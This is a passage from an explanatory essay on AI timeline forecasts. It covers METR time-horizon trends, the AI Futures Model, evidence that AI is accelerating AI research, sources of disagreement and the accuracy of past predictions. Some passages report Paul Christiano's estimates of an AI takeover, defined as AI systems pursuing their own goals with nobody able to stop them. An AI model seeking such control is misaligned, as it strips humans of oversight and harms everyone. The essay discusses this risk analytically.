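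That study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The doubling time has since fallen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's January 2026 update put it at about three and a half months for recent models, or a tenfold increase each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. The best-fitting curve jumped once when "reasoning" models arrived, then rose two to three times as steeply as before. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

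To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that corresponds to the milestone. Suppose they choose one work-year, or 2,000 hours, at 80% success. The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. Getting from there to 2,000 hours takes log₂(2,000 / 3.1), or about 9.3 doublings. Reaching three work-years takes about 10.9.

| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
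| 3.5 months | 33 months (early 2029) | 38 months (mid-2029) |
| 4 months | 37 months (mid-2029) | 44 months (start of 2030) |
| 5.5 months | 51 months (August 2030) | 60 months (May 2031) |
| 7 months | 65 months (October 2031) | 76 months (September 2032) |

Tripling the requirement adds between six and eleven months. The doubling time matters more, because it applies to all nine or ten doublings. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, so the newest models are reaching the limit of what METR can measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used another index to guess an 80% horizon of about six hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from six hours instead of 3.1 would bring every date in the table forward by about one doubling time.

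### Adding the feedback loop

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, built a model that uses time horizons and also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. This AI Futures Model forecasts when there will be an Automated Coder, an AI worth more to a leading company than its human software engineers.

The forecasting model is based on "effective compute". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up an older AI model's computation to match a newer one using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the computation and its algorithms needed half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold.

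The model starts from an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. One way to get this estimate is to choose a time horizon and find the effective compute at which the trend reaches it. The model then simulates progress towards that level. As AI improves, it does a larger share of coding tasks, so the same staff produce more code and do more research. Better algorithms then arrive sooner, effective compute grows faster, and the next AI system does more of the coding. After the Automated Coder, the model covers the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

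This loop can make the model's median date earlier than a plain extrapolation would. A simplified version starts from the same 3.1 hours and a four-month doubling time, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.3 doublings then take 25 months instead of 37, which moves the date from mid-2029 to about June 2028. Requiring three work-years adds only two more months because the later doublings are so short. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even a far higher requirement would delay the milestone by little more than a year.

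The date now depends heavily on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured. With 5% instead, the date is late 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists this dependence as one of two "huge weaknesses" of time horizons, because people disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen. The other is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

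Kokotajlo argues for a modest threshold because a coding AI doesn't need to handle the longest project a person could ever do if it improves so quickly that its horizon always stays ahead of the tasks it has to do next. In a discussion of the authors' differences published by the AI Futures Project, one of his colleagues says they don't fully understand this argument.

### The revisions of April and August 2026

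In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he required from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

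Kokotajlo's two changes shorten a plain extrapolation of the May 2026 horizon from 60 months to 37. The new doubling time came from new measurements, but the new requirement came from one person's impression of a model. The two changes moved his median by about a year and a half.

An August update added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder arrives. One uses revenue. So far, a leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The method starts with a guess at how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, then finds the matching ECI score. Revenue growth can mislead, though, because frontier companies' combined growth can speed up even if no single company's does. Todd points out that their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025,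 partly because Anthropic, which grows about tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total.

The preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model extends the trend in uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

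The threshold matters less here than it does with time horizons. If the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, the date moves by less than four months. The starting value matters more. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thinks is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and spring 2030 with 1.04.

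By contrast, Anthropic's staff surveys show a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. According to a footnote in the August post on the AI Futures Project's site, the first figure is a median from a survey of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so the rise may not be real. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that the company's survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

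The three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged the forecasters. But they chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder combine the model's results with their own adjustments.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
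| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are about two years apart, but the 90% dates are forty years apart. Lifland lengthens his forecast to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80%. All three dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

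### Benchmark tasks and real work

Critics of time horizons say METR's tasks are neater than real jobs. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked, whereas engineers at work have to find out what is wanted, deal with a large body of existing code, and judge whether the result is any good. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates how much this matters. It predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90% reliability.

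For comparison, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures give a rough doubling time if we assume that three and six hours are the middles of the two bands, and that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles. Under these assumptions, the task length at which agents succeed 35% of the time rose from about 1.7 hours in March to six hours in October. It doubled every 3.8 months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks. Other success rates between 23% and 46% give doubling times of three to five months.

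The level is much lower than METR's, however. METR's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May, but five months later OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of tasks of about that length. Extending the straight line to 80% success gives a horizon of roughly 17 minutes. A work-year is 12.7 doublings from there, which at four months each would move the date from mid-2029 to early 2031. The extrapolation goes far beyond the two bands OpenAI reported, so the 17 minutes could be badly wrong, but the gap with METR's tasks is large enough to matter.

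The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if staff now delegate harder tasks, and less if staff have learned which tasks the agents are good at.

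Modellers mostly respond to this objection by relying less on time horizons. Coding uplift measures how much AI helps with real work, so it should already reflect the effects of unclear instructions and messy code. The drawback is that the models then rely on a survey of opinions instead of a measurement.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop in the AI Futures Model assumes that better AI speeds up AI research. METR tested this assumption at Anthropic over eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the roughly twofold speed-up mentioned earlier. That figure applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

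Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

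METR is confident that a faster increase in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but thinks other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

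Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that it is hard to say exactly how much.

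OpenAI's data show a smaller change. Progress on its internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the field since late 2024. The comparison probably understates any acceleration at OpenAI, because the period since late 2024 already includes the faster trend of reasoning models. Even so, the case for a doubling comes from one company, and the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

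The important number for the model is how much of the speed-up comes from AI. If AI caused 80% of a twofold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which at the same 80% share puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached that pace by November 2026.

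Their model therefore underestimated the feedback, if METR's central figure is right. The low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), Zvi writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Lifland and colleagues responded by moving their dates earlier again. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At this milestone, which is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of reaching it by the end of 2028.

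One of their methods keeps only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and the median among those is February 2027. But those are the rare simulations in which the model was fast from the start, so the new date depends on the part of the model with the least evidence behind it. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date. Simpler extrapolations, one of which assumes only that the recent pace continues, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

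The main argument against an accelerating loop is that coding is only part of research. Researchers also need ideas, computing power for experiments, and time for training runs to finish. If coding takes half of the time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 of its old time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it twice as fast. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, reports that faster coding lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

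This may explain why Anthropic staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast, while the company's overall progress only doubled. METR treats those polls as very weak evidence. OpenAI similarly said in September that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The modellers accept that bottlenecks exist and have added some to their model. Since August it has simulated the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI. This makes very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. Halstead gives a 25% chance that unknown sequential steps will stretch that period to at least six months. The modellers also point out that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, since the overall figure already accounts for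 today's bottlenecks.

A past trend can't reflect bottlenecks that AI has yet to reach. METR saw no evidence of serious limits in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

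## Why do informed people disagree by decades?

Current forecasts for human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, though the forecasters have mostly seen the same evidence. The table lists recent forecasts and the milestone each forecaster used. Amodei's date comes from Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, and that of Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the Metaculus figures, and the blogger Scott Alexander gives his own forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

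| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Amodei, early 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work alone | One or two years away |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 |
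| Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI with all the cognitive abilities people have | About 50% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI that passes four tests, including one of robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI (every task) or FAOL (every occupation) | 50% by 2042 or 2098 |
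| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, in the judgment of an expert panel | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |

Altman's date is a goal, and companies often miss goals. The Metaculus question requires robotic skill but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs, as 80,000 Hours points out.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, forecasts an AI takeover rather than a capability. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, define a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks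 the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, and says that any number is a subjective opinion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he puts the risk for 2027 at about 10%. Only an extremely capable AI could take over, so he must think the chance of having one in 2027 is at least that high, and probably a good deal higher.

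Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no date in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They could accept several of the early dates in the table and still expect the effects to take much longer.

### How many years each disagreement explains

Comparing one person's dates for different milestones is a way to measure the effect of definitions, since the person's other beliefs stay the same. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, so for them the choice of milestone hardly matters. Alexander's median gap is four years between AI that can do most knowledge work and AI that is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in most fields. He expects AI that could produce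 a century of technological progress in one year about ten years after the first of these. In the AI Impacts survey, the choice between high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) changes the date by 56 years, perhaps partly because of the wording.

Alexander also gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. Two people who share all his beliefs could therefore name 2034 and roughly 2044, if one meant capability and the other meant use. A visible change in economic growth could take much longer. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5%, compared with 2.5% in their ordinary forecast.

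AI speeding up its own development changes a forecast more when the milestone is further away. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs 24 more years of progress at the old pace would expect it at the end of 2050. If AI has doubled the pace and the pace then stays constant, AGI arrives at the end of 2038. If the pace starts at double and doubles again every two years, AGI arrives in autumn 2031. These assumptions give dates 19 years apart for the same amount of remaining progress. For a milestone only four years away at the old pace, the same three assumptions give the end of 2030, the end of 2028 and the middle of 2028.

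Forecasters also disagree about whether AI's success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended work. If the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's own research tasks stays constant, AI would reach a one-work-year horizon in early 2031 instead of mid-2029. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an article on the writer Ramez Naam's site, argues that the gap is growing. It finds that from June to October the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If the real horizon doubled once a year instead of every four months, it would reach a work-year in mid-2039, ten years later than the benchmark trend implies.

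The last source of disagreement is how much weight to give base rates. The example below mixes a base-rate forecast with a trend forecast. The base-rate forecast uses Laplace's rule, counting AI research from 1956, and gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2097. The trend forecast assumes a constant yearly chance and has a median of 2031.

| Weight on the base rate | Year the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|
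| 0% | 2031 |
| 20% | 2033 |
| 50% | 2039 |
| 80% | 2069 |
| 100% | 2097 |

Giving the base rate a modest weight adds only two years to the forecast, while giving it a heavy weight adds nearly four decades. Apart from the definition, no other choice can explain as much of the disagreement as this weight. New benchmark results can't settle it directly, and can only persuade people that the trend deserves more weight than the years of failure.

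The figures in years can't be added together, because the beliefs depend on each other. AI research is partly open-ended, so people who think AI is weak at open-ended work will also doubt that it can speed up its own development much. They then have less reason to abandon the base rate. A single disagreement about how well AI handles open-ended work could therefore put two people decades apart.

### The case for slow effects

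The case for slow effects begins with the claim that AI does far worse on open-ended work than its benchmark scores suggest. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents try to carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The best evidence on the other side comes from a Center for AI Safety benchmark made from jobs of about ten hours that clients had given to freelancers. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's summary that AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. This result is hard to dismiss because the jobs were real work, not puzzles designed for machines. But a client's brief is much clearer than the question of what to research next, and the rejected papers are closer to the work that the feedback loop needs.

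*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that even very capable technologies spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it calls "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. Alexander points out that a company adopting computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could provide all of these itself. AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them, so he guesses ten for AI. He thinks regulation is a much stronger reason to expect delay, although it has delayed Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, by only about five years.

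Some steps also seem to take a fixed amount of time, however clever the researchers are, such as waiting to see what happens to patients in a clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues accept this as a starting point, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. This weakens the slow case as a forecast, because the pace then depends partly on political choices. Governments could make those choices quickly in an emergency, as they did with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, or take decades over them.

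Alexander also gives the argument that effects will be slow because people have to use and tinker with each generation of technology before anyone can invent the next. If a generation takes more than a year to spread, no AI could produce a century of progress in one year. He replies that the rate of invention has risen by many orders of magnitude since prehistory, so a much faster rate must be possible. That is true, but the rise took thousands of years, so it tells us little about whether the rate could rise as much again within ten.

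### The case for fast effects

People who expect fast effects start from the claim that AI will keep improving at least at its present pace. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years. He thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely. Judging by the progress since 2018, he says, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything. One objection is that computing power may become scarce. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage from about 2028 and thinks it could slow progress more than he assumes. He also says improvement may be harder at the top of the human range, where AI has less human work to learn from.

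Christiano expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more progress in October 2026 than the previous decade had. He considers machine learning similar enough for the same thing to happen there. But a computer can check a proof, while testing an idea in machine learning takes an experiment, and large experiments need a lot of expensive hardware. Christiano agrees that machine learning is messier and more dependent on computing power, but replies that it also gets far more money and attention than mathematics does, because automating it is a major goal of the leading AI companies.

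The case for fast progress depends on improvements building on each other. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that they do, though much of its evidence is secret. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the published report is "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

Finally, a very capable AI has to change the world without long delays. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that it will simply overcome the obstacles "technological determinism", and say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share it. They object that this belief ignores the organisations, laws and habits through which any technology takes effect. Christiano answers partly that people, companies and countries face risks if they refuse to use AI when their rivals use it,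 so they may give it power before they have learned to supervise it. His takeover scenario doesn't require institutions to adopt AI willingly, but it does require systems with the goal and the ability to take over.

The two sides agree on more than their dates suggest. Kapoor (2025) describes what both accept in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. Both think AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029 and yet have as large an economic impact as the internet. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They disagree mostly about what would happen once AI became much more capable than in that 2029 scenario.

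### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Many forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the forecasts of fifteen people and groups who have published more than one, using roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

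The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted by years. In December 2025 its model's typical date was May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, 一色 estimates the change from the earlier forecast at about four years and attributes it mainly to adding physical limits such as power shortages, slow data-centre construction and chip supply. Eleven months later the modellers expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027.

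Christiano changed his mind even faster. In September he estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. By November his estimate for the next year had risen to about 10%. Over the same two months, he raised his probability that progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two thirds.

Going from 50% to two thirds changes the odds from even to 2 to 1, so he treated the new evidence as roughly twice as likely if progress will keep accelerating as if it won't. That is a fairly cautious response to two months in which AI did so much new mathematics and METR reported from inside Anthropic. But the higher chance of acceleration can't explain the whole change in his estimate of the risk. If a takeover needs sustained acceleration, and nothing else had changed, this increase would have raised the 4% to only 5.3%. He must also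 have changed his mind about how soon AI could be dangerous, how it would behave, or how well people would respond.

Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they can see coming. When many dates move the same way, forecasters may therefore simply be following the latest model, or they may be responding to a real surprise. Because they all read the same charts and reports, their agreement about the direction counts as roughly one piece of evidence, however many of them there are.

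Some of the movement in 2025 was also to be expected without any surprises. Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI should move the median one year later for each year that passes without it. Metaculus dates moved two years later in the year to February 2026, so about half of that shift could reflect the passing of time. Other people had specific reasons for moving their dates. Greenblatt had thought AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but it didn't, and much larger training runs, including the one for GPT-5, didn't produce a big jump.

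In 2026, forecasters had stronger evidence for moving their dates earlier, since measured progress did speed up and the AI Futures model had given METR's central result less than a 4% chance. Zvi thinks people should have made many of November's revisions months earlier, because the companies were already saying that AI was speeding up their research. If so, these forecasters reacted too little in the summer rather than too much in November. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

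Readers who suspect that a forecaster overreacts to new evidence could average their recent dates. Kokotajlo's three published medians for the Automated Coder between the start of 2026 and August were late 2029, mid-2028 and November 2027. Their average is about September 2028, ten months later than his August forecast. Readers who think he uses evidence well can use only his newest date. In his case, the choice matters less than the uncertainty in any single forecast.

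### Incentives and selection

AI companies benefit when people expect a lot from AI, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join them. Anthropic measured the resulting gap by comparing 1,334 of its staff with 10,980 US adults, both surveyed in August 2026 (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). On average, staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%.

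Anthropic staff and the public hardly disagree about what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect it to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each task in the survey, 19% to 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of staff think so.

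TecnoAndroid concludes that privileged access to new models doesn't explain the gap, since such access should also affect opinions about the present. That is a good argument, but staff may know more about the speed of progress than about its current level. Zvi points out that people who look only at public models could see one big step and otherwise unchanged progress, while the unreleased models show steady acceleration. The staff's forecasts could therefore contain information that the public lacks.

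Experience with AI may explain part of the gap. Of Americans who have never used AI, 28% think it will be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of Americans who regularly use it at work and 96% of Anthropic staff. If using AI caused the whole difference between the first two groups, it would account for 28 of the 68 percentage points between non-users and staff. But people who already expect a lot from AI are probably more likely to use it, so the true effect is likely smaller.

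The survey answers also produce very different growth forecasts when Anthropic's researchers put them into their economic model. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the median forecast for growth in 2030 is 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. The largest cause of this gap is how much time people believe AI saves. Even the public's figure seems high. When Karger and colleagues asked a smaller sample of the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.5%, the same as for economists. The model may therefore produce higher growth forecasts from a given set of beliefs than the people who hold them would make.

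The people who warn about AI have incentives too. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone. The most worried forecasters also form a small circle (Christiano and Cotra are married), so they don't reach their views independently. But Christiano's advice that companies should slow down goes against the commercial interests of the company whose foundation he helps to govern.

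Academics who expect slow effects also have something at stake. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published their position while announcing a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which would have less to study if bottlenecks turned out not to matter. Economists mostly study past technologies, which spread slowly, and this may make them slow to notice an exception.

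Professional forecasters have less reason to promote or dismiss AI, but selection affects them as well. 80,000 Hours compares two groups with strong forecasting records who used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters with little special knowledge of AI gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group that had followed AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, so who took part doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't determine what someone will think about AI, and the people most willing to study AI tend to already think it important.

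Karger and colleagues found small differences between the groups they surveyed and much larger ones within them, which suggests that employers and professions don't determine what people believe. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, their sample had 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 25 policy experts but only 27 people from the AI industry, so the comparison could miss a moderate difference between industry and the rest. The finding is still good evidence that where someone works is less useful for predicting their forecast than what they think AI will do to the economy.

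## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Forecasts about AI progress have been both too early and too late. The founders of the field expected machines to match people before the end of the twentieth century. In the last few years, AI has improved at tests, coding and mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. Some well-known recent forecasts still predicted advances too early, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic growth and jobs by now.

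### The early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program settled a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. By a stricter standard, the date might be May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The mathematician Noga Alon, quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, thinks this was arguably the best-known problem in its branch of geometry.

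Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

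These researchers had seen computers do things that people find hard, such as proving theorems and solving puzzles, and assumed that the things people find easy would soon follow. Seeing, walking and understanding ordinary speech turned out to be much harder to program. This pattern is now known as Moravec's paradox.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to see whether such mistakes were typical. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and of earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction among both experts and non-experts was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

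Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes Platt's law, which says that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is far enough off that nobody asks which line of research will get there, but close enough that listeners expect to see it. Someone who always says thirty years will eventually be right, but only because AI happens to arrive thirty years after one of those forecasts.

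### Researchers' forecasts for single tasks

In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that machines had done ten of the tasks by early 2023. The researchers' answers had implied about nine. Their Brier score, where 0 is perfect, was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 or 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast.

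Most of that success came from getting the overall pace right. Somebody who knew in advance that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and scored about 0.21. The researchers did only slightly better. Levermore also had to judge for himself whether AI had achieved each task, and his method of rounding the researchers' probabilities made their forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

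When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counts nine tasks that machines had done by early 2023, all of them earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some forecasts were years too late. An AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT did five of the tasks three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

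Respondents seem to have forecast in much the same way in 2016 and 2022, putting easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. The typical forecast date was three years later in the second survey. These forecasts were about right in 2016 because the field happened to need roughly that long, but badly wrong in 2022 because the middling tasks were by then months away or already done. Their accuracy over the first six years was therefore a poor guide to the next few months.

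Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, where the forecasts clearly beat a simple baseline, Laplace's rule of succession. The improvement was about 30% smaller on the 56 questions about AI, although those questions may have been harder.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

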